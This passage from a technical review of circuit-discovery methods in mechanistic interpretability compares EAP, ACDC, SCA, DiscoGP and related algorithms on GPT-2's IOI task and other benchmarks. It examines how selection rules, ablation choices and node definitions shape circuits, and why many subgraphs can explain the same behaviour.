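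Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods are prone to different errors. Suppose a method reports a certain stage in 95% of models that have it and in 40% of models that don't. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 2.4, which raises the probability that a model has the stage from 50% to 70%. If a second method has the same error rates and its errors are independent, both methods report the stage in 90% of models with it and 16% of models without it. The likelihood ratio is then 5.6, and the probability rises to 85%. But if the second method makes the same errors as the first on every model, its result always matches the first and the probability stays at 70%.

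Discovery methods often share biases. EAP and EAP-IG both multiply the same change in activation by a gradient. Methods that select edges from a graph with layer-skipping connections also tend to find hubs in early layers and integrators in late ones, so several of them could agree on early hubs without adding much evidence that the model works this way.

### Six algorithms on the IOI task

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used their toolkit, CircuitKIT, to run six algorithms on GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Four of them, ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, and EAP-GP, need corrupted prompts. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that averages the gradient along a path adapted to the model instead of a straight line. The other two, IBCircuit and CD-T, use only clean prompts. IBCircuit trains a mask with a penalty for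 keeping too much of the model. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the network.

| Algorithm | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, ablation | Known heads in top 15 nodes | Jaccard index with known heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 | 0.429 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 | 0.429 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 | 0.500 |
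| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 | 0.071 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 | 0.200 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.000 |

Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the corrupted prompt in the patching test and is set to zero in the ablation test. The known heads are 15 heads that Seth and colleagues took from Wang and colleagues' circuit. The counts in the fourth column follow from the published recall figures.

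The three EAP variants each find nine or ten of the known heads, but their scores are so similar that this is closer to one result than to three. Wang and colleagues found the known heads by patching in values from altered prompts, and EAP estimates the effect of that patching, so some of the overlap between EAP's heads and theirs may reflect the shared approach.

Seth and colleagues describe CD-T's circuit as equally faithful but sharing no heads with the known circuit. However, the faithfulness and overlap columns seem to describe different subgraphs. The overlap covers only the top 15 nodes. In another experiment with the same sparsity setting, the circuit kept 70% of all nodes, which for GPT-2 small would be about 109 of 156. If the faithfulness test used a circuit of that size, the circuit could include many of the known heads ranked below the top 15.

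Twelve of CD-T's top 15 nodes are MLP blocks, which can't match a list of only attention heads. The other three are heads, and three chosen at random would miss all 15 known heads 72% of the time. The zero overlap therefore shows that CD-T ranks MLP blocks first, but it is weak evidence that CD-T found a different route through the attention heads. GPT-2 small does need its MLP blocks for this task, so CD-T may have found real components that the head-level account omits.

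The two faithfulness tests also rank the algorithms differently. EAP-GP finds the most known heads and has perfect faithfulness under patching, but under ablation it beats only ACDC. The four algorithms that use corrupted prompts all score higher under patching than under ablation, and the other two score higher under ablation. With six algorithms and one random seed, this could be a coincidence, but methods might also be expected to do best on tests that resemble their own scoring step.

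### How much of the ACDC result comes from its settings

ACDC is the least faithful of the six algorithms on both tests, but the experiment fixed the size of its circuit. ACDC normally keeps every edge that passes its threshold. Seth and colleagues instead converted its edges into a ranking of nodes and kept the same number of nodes as for the other algorithms. If ACDC's own circuit was smaller than that, the added nodes must have been ones it had pruned. Seth and colleagues attribute the low scores to this conversion rather than to ACDC's search. Running ACDC at its natural size would test this explanation, but they report no such run.

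The nodes that ACDC selected support their explanation. Its top 15 include all 12 heads in layer 10 and no MLP blocks. It would be surprising if every head in one layer were among the most important in the model. A complete layer looks more like the result of many nodes having equal scores and the program taking them in order.

The reference list matters here too. Six of the 26 heads in the full IOI circuit are in layer 10 (one name mover, one negative name mover and four backups). ACDC's top 15 would contain at least six known heads instead of two if compared with the full list. The higher count doesn't show that ACDC works well, because any procedure that returned all of layer 10 would do as well. Neither count is a good measure of how ACDC performs on this task.

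### Stages that drop out of the IOI circuit

A total count of known heads can hide which stage of a pipeline is missing. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) breaks the comparison down by class for its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which ranks components without corrupted prompts.

SCA starts with 100 prompts for a task and five paraphrases of each. For every prompt, it calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over the paraphrases, so that effects of wording tend to cancel. It then takes all the heads in a layer together and uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors. It keeps the directions that account for 95% of the squared size of the gradients. The score of head *u* in layer *l* is

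$$I(u) = c_l \, s_u,$$

where $c_l$ measures how closely the layer's gradients for different prompts point the same way, and $s_u$ is the head's share of the main directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

On the IOI task, SCA and EAP-IG look equally good at the top of the ranking. The first ten heads from each method all belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. But the order differs:

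| Class | Mean rank, SCA | Mean rank, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| S-inhibition heads | 5.8 | 6.8 |

SCA's ranks for the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads add up to 30. The lowest possible total for seven heads is 28, so these two classes fill nearly all the top places. The EAP methods rank the induction and duplicate-token heads between 15th and 50th, but Zhang and colleagues report that SCA does not isolate these heads. This is the main reason SCA has a lower average precision over the whole ranking (0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89), meaning it places the known heads later overall.

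A researcher who kept only SCA's first ten heads would probably describe a model that suppresses one name and outputs the other, but say little about how it detects the repeated name. This is partly because the score includes a factor, $c_l$, that is the same for every head in a layer and peaks at about 0.60 in layers 6 to 8. The duplicate-token heads are in layers 0 and 3, and three of the four induction heads are in layer 5, so most of the detection stage has a lower factor regardless of what the individual heads do.

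Another possible reason is that the detection stage may include heads that GPT-2 small also uses for tasks other than IOI. Zhang and colleagues ran SCA on twelve tasks and labeled nine early heads "universal" because they matter across all of them. One is head 0.1, which Wang and colleagues classify as a duplicate-token head. If it does support many tasks, whether the detection stage belongs in the circuit depends on whether the researcher wants to know what IOI requires or what distinguishes it from other tasks.

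SCA and EAP-IG both identify the name movers and S-inhibition heads as important, which is more informative than agreement between two versions of EAP. But the two methods are not independent, because both rely on gradients and, on the IOI task, both measure the difference between the logits of the two names.

The middle stage of the circuit can also disappear. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* describes a method that uses attribution patching to choose a promising subgraph and then applies edge pruning within it. In its IOI case study, attribution patching alone removes S-inhibition heads when the circuit has to be very small, but the hybrid method keeps them. Without those heads, the diagram includes the name movers but not what keeps them from attending to the subject.

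The hybrid method's second step can only remove edges from the subgraph that the first step chose, so the S-inhibition heads must have survived a looser cutoff on attribution scores. Attribution patching therefore did detect these heads, but it ranked their edges too low for a very small circuit. The stage is missing from that circuit because of where the cutoff was set.

This may seem to conflict with the EAP-IG results, where S-inhibition heads have a mean rank of 6.8 out of 144 heads. The difference could come from using different versions of attribution patching, or from ranking heads in one case and edges in the other. Suppose one head has 20 edges that each score 0.05, and another has a single edge that scores 0.5. The first head has twice the total score, but a threshold of 0.1 per edge removes it and keeps the second. A head that works through many weak connections, as a hub might,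 is especially likely to be removed this way.

### Changing the selection rule alone

Changing the selection rule while keeping the scores fixed shows more directly how much the rule matters. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, did this in an entry to a competition for circuit discovery methods. They kept EAP-IG for scoring and compared the usual greedy search with three alternatives:

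- The ratio rule reserves a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and fills the rest by absolute score.
- Bootstrapping recalculates the scores on ten random resamples of the prompts, uses the average, and drops edges whose scores are too uncertain.
- Integer programming searches for the set of edges with the highest total score that fits the size limit, instead of adding edges one at a time.

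They tested circuits of many sizes and measured the average gap between faithfulness and its ideal value of 1. Lower figures are better. These are the validation results for the IOI task:

| Selection rule | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| Ratio rule | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.061 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.097 | 0.285 | 0.035 |
| Integer programming | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

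No rule is best on all three models. Bootstrapping is the best for Gemma and by far the worst for the other two. The ratio rule looks good for GPT-2 small, but Nikankin and colleagues chose the ratio separately for each model and task to get the best validation result. On the test prompts, combining the ratio rule with integer programming reduced the gap only from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

Integer programming was much better than greedy search at maximizing the total score, but this barely improved faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores measure importance imperfectly. Two selection rules can therefore choose different edges from the same scores and produce about equally faithful circuits.

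The study doesn't report which heads each rule kept, but the effect on one IOI role is easy to predict. The negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, so their edges should have negative scores. The benchmark ranks edges by signed score when the aim is to find components that help with the task, so these edges come last. It ranks edges by absolute score when the aim is to reproduce the model's behavior, so these edges can come near the top. A small circuit could therefore include or exclude all the negative name movers, depending only on whether the rule ignores the sign.

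In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, even the sign of the score varied across the ten samples for 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores. The bootstrapping rule should remove such edges, but it probably lets many through. The spread of scores across resamples already estimates the standard error, but the rule divides it by the square root of the number of resamples, so its intervals are too narrow. With ten resamples, a supposed 95% interval is closer to a 46% interval.

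The integer program and the greedy method's clean-up both require every intermediate node to have an incoming and an outgoing edge. The fact that both find complete paths from input to output is therefore not evidence about the model.

### Hubs chosen by the order of a list

A selection rule also has to break ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show that the way it breaks them can determine which heads look like hubs. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They then extracted circuits from a dense model and from one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero.

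For each circuit, Sheng and Fu listed the ten heads with the most routing connections, which are its topological hubs. On examples that both models solved, the two models' lists had a mean Jaccard index of 0.666, equivalent to about eight heads in common. However, many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke these ties by numerical order, which was the same for both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common. On examples where the models came close to the right answer, it fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

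In an extreme case, all 1,024 heads in each model would have the same number of connections. Taking them in order would then select the first ten heads in both models and give a Jaccard index of 1, while two random choices of ten would share only about 0.1 heads on average.

This experiment compares two models, so it doesn't test whether two methods agree on one model. But the extracted graphs and scores stayed fixed while the tie-breaking changed, so the drop comes entirely from the selection rule. Sheng and Fu also scored the heads by adding up estimated effects of individual weights. These scores had no ties at the cut-off, and the mean overlap was 0.006, about the same as for random lists. The two models may still work in similar ways, but the shared list of hubs was not good evidence of it.

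### Changing the prompts, settings and ablation

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) examine how much EAP-IG's circuits vary when the prompts or settings change. They use GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

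| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement (bootstrap) | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generating new prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample. The bootstrap figure supports this, but the figures for fresh samples and paraphrasing show considerably less variation. It's unclear why the bootstrap produces so much more variation than fresh samples, since it is supposed to imitate the variation between them. The averages also cover different tasks, because the paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement. For GPT-2 small, the Jaccard values form several clusters, which suggests that the method settles on one of a few distinct circuits rather than varying continuously.

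The effect of settings is clearest in the greater-than task with the instruction-tuned Llama model. Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven configurations with the most central of them, which has 28 edges and is the reference in the table below. The last column is calculated from the published circuit sizes and Jaccard indices.

| Score | How scores combine | Replacement values | Edges | Error | Edges shared with the reference |
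|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 | 0.19 | 28 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 16 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 3 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean for each position | 33 | 0.41 | 14 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.20 | 4 |
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.20 | 15 |
| Gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs only | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 13 |

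The first two rows differ only in the ablation. Using mean values added 12 edges and removed none, so the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one, and their Jaccard index of 0.571 reflects only the added edges. Roles that depend on counting edges could still change, since a relay in the smaller circuit might have several more connections in the larger one.

Changing only how the scores combine has a much larger effect. The circuit based on medians shares at most three of its ten edges with the corresponding circuit based on sums, but both have an error of 0.20. Interpolating activations instead of inputs also yields a largely different circuit with the same error. In these cases we can't use the error to choose between the circuits, although the circuits would support different pipeline readings.

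The results for the other two tasks are harder to use, because disagreement between circuits that perform badly is not evidence that adequate methods would disagree. The circuits for this model have errors of 0.69 to 0.82 on IOI and 0.73 to 0.76 on subject-verb agreement, so they disagree with the model on most prompts. Some IOI circuits have only three edges. The search starts with 30 edges and stops as soon as it finds a path from input to output, which may be far too early.

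The choice of ablation also affects how faithful a circuit appears after it has been discovered. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.85 when values outside it are replaced with corrupted ones, but −2.61 when they are set to zero. The second score means that the isolated circuit favors complying with harmful requests more strongly than the full model favors complying with benign ones. Calling this subgraph a refusal pipeline would therefore be reasonable based on the first test but not the second.

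### When stability is mostly a matter of size

High overlap between repeated runs can come from large circuits. If two circuits each keep a random 70% of the nodes, their expected Jaccard index is about

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7 + 0.7 - 0.7^2} = 0.54.$$

Two random circuits with 1% of the nodes each would have an index of only about 0.005.

Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three prompt samples for each of two tasks in six models, and found mean Jaccard indices of 0.80 to 0.92 between the resulting circuits. If these circuits kept 70% of the nodes, as in their other experiments with the same sparsity setting, more than half of that overlap would occur by chance. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and identical circuits are 1, the indices would range from about 0.57 to 0.82. The method is still fairly stable, but less so than it appears from the raw indices.

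Sheng and Fu report a more extreme example. When they extracted circuits twice from the same model, the sets of connections had a Jaccard index of 0.78 to 0.80. For the model with 75% of its weights at zero, random sets of the same size had an index of 0.75 to 0.77. The rankings agreed more than chance would predict, so extraction was not random, but the overlap alone would make it look much more repeatable than it was.

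Circuits can also be stable but inaccurate. When Méloux and colleagues replaced the usual corrupted prompts with random noise in the token embeddings, high noise levels made the circuits more similar to one another but increased their errors.

### Changing what counts as a node

A topological role can change just because the researcher divides the model differently. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads affect a name mover's query, and the names in the prompt supply its keys. If the name mover is one node, it has at least two incoming edges and looks like an integrator. If its query and key are separate nodes, each may have only one incoming edge and so look like a relay. Under either division, the attention score is the product of the query and the key, so it depends on them jointly, and the head meets the causal definition of an integrator.

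Sheng and Fu compared graphs with merged and separate queries and keys, but only by size. The share of nodes in the circuit changed by at most 0.024 at their main setting, where pruning could continue until the loss reached 0.12. Three groups of models with different training also ranked in the same order by circuit size in both representations. A claim that one group has larger circuits than another therefore seems robust to the choice of representation. But the order changed when they tightened the loss limit from 0.08 to 0.04, so the claim still depends on the threshold.

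Dividing the model more finely can also affect faithfulness. Seth and colleagues ran EAP and EAP-IG on the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B, first with whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes and then with individual neurons and the separate dimensions of each head's output:

| Method | Node size | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Heads and blocks | 0.958 | 0.215 |
| EAP | Neurons and dimensions | 0.893 | −0.350 |
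| EAP-IG | Heads and blocks | 1.000 | 0.346 |
| EAP-IG | Neurons and dimensions | 1.000 | 0.241 |

Both methods kept 70% of the units each time. EAP's performance drops more with the finer division, which Seth and colleagues attribute to noisier gradient estimates for small units. They don't compare which heads the fine-grained circuits use, so the experiment can't show whether a head that looks important as a whole remains important when its parts are evaluated separately.

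The word "neuron" is ambiguous here as well. By default, CircuitKIT treats each dimension of an MLP block's input and output as a neuron. This experiment used the more common definition, in which neurons are the hidden units inside the block. Two neuron-level circuits reported from the same toolkit could therefore contain different kinds of nodes.

### The missing test of a full pipeline

No published study appears to take a complete reading, with relays, hubs and integrators all defined in advance, and check it with a second discovery method. The comparisons above mostly report faithfulness, circuit size or overlap. Zhang and colleagues come closest for the IOI circuit because they report ranks for some classes of heads, but they take the classes from Wang and colleagues and don't test whether each head still has its assigned role. Chen and colleagues address roles more directly by finding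 that the mix of AND, OR and ADDER gates depends on the method, but their finding concerns proportions rather than particular heads.

The evidence for the IOI pipeline is therefore uneven. Several methods find name movers and S-inhibition heads, although attribution patching can miss the S-inhibition heads when the circuit is very small. The detection stage is less robust to the choice of method, since SCA largely misses it.

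A proper test would apply the same role definitions to both circuits and report each node's role, or note that the node is missing. The second method should also differ from the first in more than how it estimates gradients. CD-T would be a reasonable choice for the IOI circuit because it needs neither gradients nor corrupted prompts, but the comparison would have to rank attention heads separately from MLP blocks. Otherwise, MLP blocks would again fill most of the top ranks and leave too few heads to compare.

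## When many subgraphs do the same job

Two discovery methods can return different circuits without either being wrong, because both circuits may reproduce the behavior. The model may also contain many more subgraphs that do so equally well. If a researcher infers a role from one of these circuits, that role needs further justification, because the evidence for the circuit supports the others too.

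### What it means to identify a circuit

In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Suppose *y* = (*a* + *b*)*x*. Enough data on *x* and *y* will determine *a* + *b*, so the sum is identifiable. But *a* and *b* are not individually identifiable, because *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 fit the data exactly as well as *a* = 3 and *b* = 2.

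For circuits, let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all subgraphs that meet a method's criteria, for instance

$$\mathcal{C} = \{\,C : \text{error}(C) \le \varepsilon,\ |C| \le k\,\},$$

where |*C*| is the number of edges. The evidence identifies the circuit if $\mathcal{C}$ has exactly one member. It identifies a role if the role is the same in every member, however many there are. Repeating a discovery run does not test for this. A deterministic method returns the same circuit every time, even if a million others would have met the criteria.

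### Counting every explanation of a toy network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, worked with networks so small that they could try every subgraph. Their main example computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They ran each subgraph with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR without error. For each of these 85 circuits, they then looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. They found an average of 535.8 labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

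One neuron can have several labels. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if an output of 1 or more counts as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. By the causal definition it isn't an integrator, because it only adds its inputs.

The totals overstate the number of different mechanisms, because adding an idle edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits still leaves more than one explanation.

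They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carry each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each candidate placement by replacing those neurons' activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm would imply. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Incompatible explanations can therefore pass even a test based on interventions.

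As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that results from toy networks may not carry over to language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple circuits to disappear in larger models should explain why.

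### The same task with rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five models from Pythia, an open family of language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, then a target word, followed by ten distractors and the same five words again. The model should then repeat the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on Pythia's training text, or from a control sample that reflects natural frequencies. The same rule solves the task in every condition. For each model and condition, they generated three sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits.

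In the four models larger than 70M, each circuit recovers at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The 70M model's results are less reliable because it gets only 30% to 67% of the prompts right. Every circuit in the study beats 100 random subgraphs of the same size. The circuits also look specialized. In the 1.4B model, only 27% of the edges in a set of five circuits appear in all five conditions, and circuits for rare words are larger than circuits for common ones.

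| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Circuit accuracy, own band | Circuit accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Changing the band changes the circuit only slightly more than drawing new prompts from the same band does. The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

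Transfer between bands is asymmetric, which the averages don't show. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands reach 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reach only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Larger circuits and harder prompts would produce the same result without a separate mechanism for rare words. In a second task, where the model chooses between "is" and "are", circuits again transfer well between bands, but the asymmetry reverses in four of the five models.

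The circuits share a core of edges that are present in at least three of the five conditions. In the 1.4B model, the edges present in all five recover only 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges present in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M.

Bayat Makou and colleagues further report that adding edges specific to one band to the strict core raises accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In all five models, the gain on the home band equals the gap between the core and the full circuit (0.756 and 0.76 in the 1.4B model), yet the paper also finds that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. These findings are hard to reconcile if the added edges were unique to one band. Most likely, they included everything in the band's circuit outside the strict core, even edges that other bands also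 use. If so, the 81% to 97% result would show that whole circuits transfer, but would be little evidence about edges unique to one band.

The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt's target at least 94% of the time. But this result is from the layer where swapping worked best, which is late in the network (layer 21 of 24 in the 1.4B model). By then the stream may already contain the answer, regardless of which mechanism produced it.

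In this study, the strict core's accuracy depends heavily on how it is evaluated. It is 0.12 to 0.62 under edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the core's own edges intact, and 0.51 to 0.99 under source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of its nodes intact. The difference reaches 85 percentage points in the 1.4B model. However, the strict core is deliberately incomplete. Source-level evaluation can inflate the accuracy of full circuits in that model much less, because their edge-level accuracy is already 0.88.

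### Could the study have detected a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two different solutions. One cue means the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another means it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of those seven, ablating attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse.

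The same discovery procedure then found clear differences in all six. Circuits for the same rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Their accuracy on the other rule was 0.58, compared with 0.50 for guessing between the two scored answers. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms when one uses attention and the other uses MLP blocks, but it is less clear whether it would detect subtler differences.

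The transfer test has an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. It found a small advantage in all five models, between 0.016 and 0.029. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that the ablation method caused this advantage, because it disappears when they replace activations with zeros. But in the three largest models, zero ablation reduces all the gains to 0.004 or less, which leaves almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the own-band advantage in those models grows to between 0.048 and 0.069, but it varies too much to be statistically significant. A weak specialization for word frequency therefore remains possible. ACDC also makes one decision per edge for all token positions, so the study would miss bands that use the same edge at different positions.

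### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

Repeated runs may keep returning similar circuits even if very different ones exist. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, therefore searched for different ones deliberately. They start with DiscoGP, a mask method that looks for a subgraph able to perform the task with every other edge set to zero. Once it has found one such subgraph, *R*, they train a new mask with an added penalty,

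$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

where |*E*| is the number of edges in the model and σ(*l*<sub>e</sub>) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the mask favors keeping edge *e*. Reusing an edge of *R* now has a cost, so training prefers other edges if they work equally well.

On the IOI task in GPT-2, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both give the right name the higher probability on every test prompt, but they share only 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041). Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues found similar pairs for eight other benchmark tasks. They conclude that GPT-2 has several distinct mechanisms for a task, all active in normal operation.

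The low overlap is convincing, but the claim of separate mechanisms is less so. If the two circuits were independent, removing one should leave the other working. Yet when the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still there. Either the 96 common edges are essential or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. (The training also rewards circuits whose removal destroys performance.)

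The shared edges seem to matter. Across 20 runs with the overlap penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit and 11 appeared in every circuit. Chance would produce essentially no edges common to all 20, and these 11 alone solve over 90% of the prompts. Chen and colleagues reduced them to a chain of three edges, which solves 86.7%. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value of head 10.7, then to the output.

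Wang and colleagues classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to and so works against the task. Here it is the only attention head in the circuit. No edge carries information to the head's query or key, so it should attend equally to every position. If it lowers the logit of each name it attends to, it lowers the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. The circuit can then get the right answer without detecting a repeated name or steering attention away from it. This explanation is untested, but if it is correct, the same head has opposite effects on the task in two circuits that both perform it.

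Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. When they prohibited the edges, DiscoGP could no longer find a circuit that solved the IOI task, but it could when they split the task by the order of the names. However, splitting makes the task easier because the answer is always the first name in one half and the second name in the other, so a circuit could rely on position alone.

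The study also varied only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer, keeping the threshold fixed. The resulting IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 appeared in every circuit. With zero ablation, the average was 2,195 edges, and only 302 appeared in every circuit. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so at least half of the edges in a typical circuit depend on an order that has no meaning in the model.

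The number of circuits that qualify also depends on how strict the criterion is. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with two different losses. The lowest Jaccard index between two IOI circuits was 0.064 when the loss concerned only the correct answer, and 0.340 when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution. Choosing correctly between two names is a weak requirement that many subgraphs can meet without computing the answer the way the model does.

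A counting argument gives reason to expect many solutions. Suppose a model has 30 edges, and each adds between 0 and 1 to the output. These edges have over a billion subsets, whose sums all lie between 0 and 30. If we divide that range into 30,000 equal intervals, at least one must contain the sums of more than 35,000 subsets, all within 0.001 of each other. Chen and colleagues extend this argument to prove that different faithful circuits exist, assuming that the model is approximately linear near the inputs in question. That assumption fits relays better than integrators, whose inputs do not simply add.

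### One subgraph that merges several mechanisms

Discovery can also fail in the opposite way, by returning a single circuit for several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) produced this failure on purpose in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model must track which object is in which box, and ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

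| Circuit discovered on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, but the mixed circuit is faithful on both. Of its edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Faithfulness can't reveal the mixture because the model can use whichever part of the circuit each prompt requires.

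Merging subgraphs from different prompts can create roles that no node plays on any single prompt. Suppose the model uses the path S→H→P→Y on half the prompts and S→H→Q→Y on the other half. The merged diagram shows H sending information to two nodes and Y combining two inputs. H looks like a small hub and Y like an integrator, although both are in a simple chain on every prompt.

Rai and colleagues then tested whether this can happen within one task. They wrote variants of each task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, discovered a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the loss in faithfulness was larger than sampling noise.

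| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven IOI pairs transferred in both directions, which is a reason to be cautious about treating its IOI circuit as a single mechanism. The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something more, and some of the losses may be small. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Structural overlap would not have been a good guide here, since the median Jaccard index is 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way.

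As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by which edges have high attribution scores, then discover a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the groups mostly separated the two variants. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four cases, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than chance, so it can help researchers look for separate mechanisms but can't establish that they exist.

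### Whether non-uniqueness defeats a role claim

The argument against role claims is that a researcher reads a node's role from one circuit when other circuits meet the same criteria, and in some of them the node has a different role or is missing. Nothing in the evidence favors the first circuit, so the evidence does not establish that the node has this role in the model.

Non-uniqueness is a strong objection to roles based on counting edges, because those roles can differ between equally faithful circuits. It is a much weaker objection to causal roles that a researcher measures in the full model, because those measurements don't depend on any circuit. Non-uniqueness still affects which nodes the researcher chooses to measure.

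The argument also needs more than a difference in edges, because a role could be the same in every equivalent circuit even if the heads differ. In the earlier example of an OR gate with two interchangeable inputs, A1 and A2, a minimal circuit keeps only one of them. Both minimal circuits have a head that relays S to the gate, but only one uses A1. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) makes a similar point about comparing models. A list of heads may be enough to describe one model, but generalizing to others requires a different standard of sameness. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason for this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They retrained the same architectures from different starting points and found that heads in the middle layers matched least well, while the residual stream was comparatively stable.

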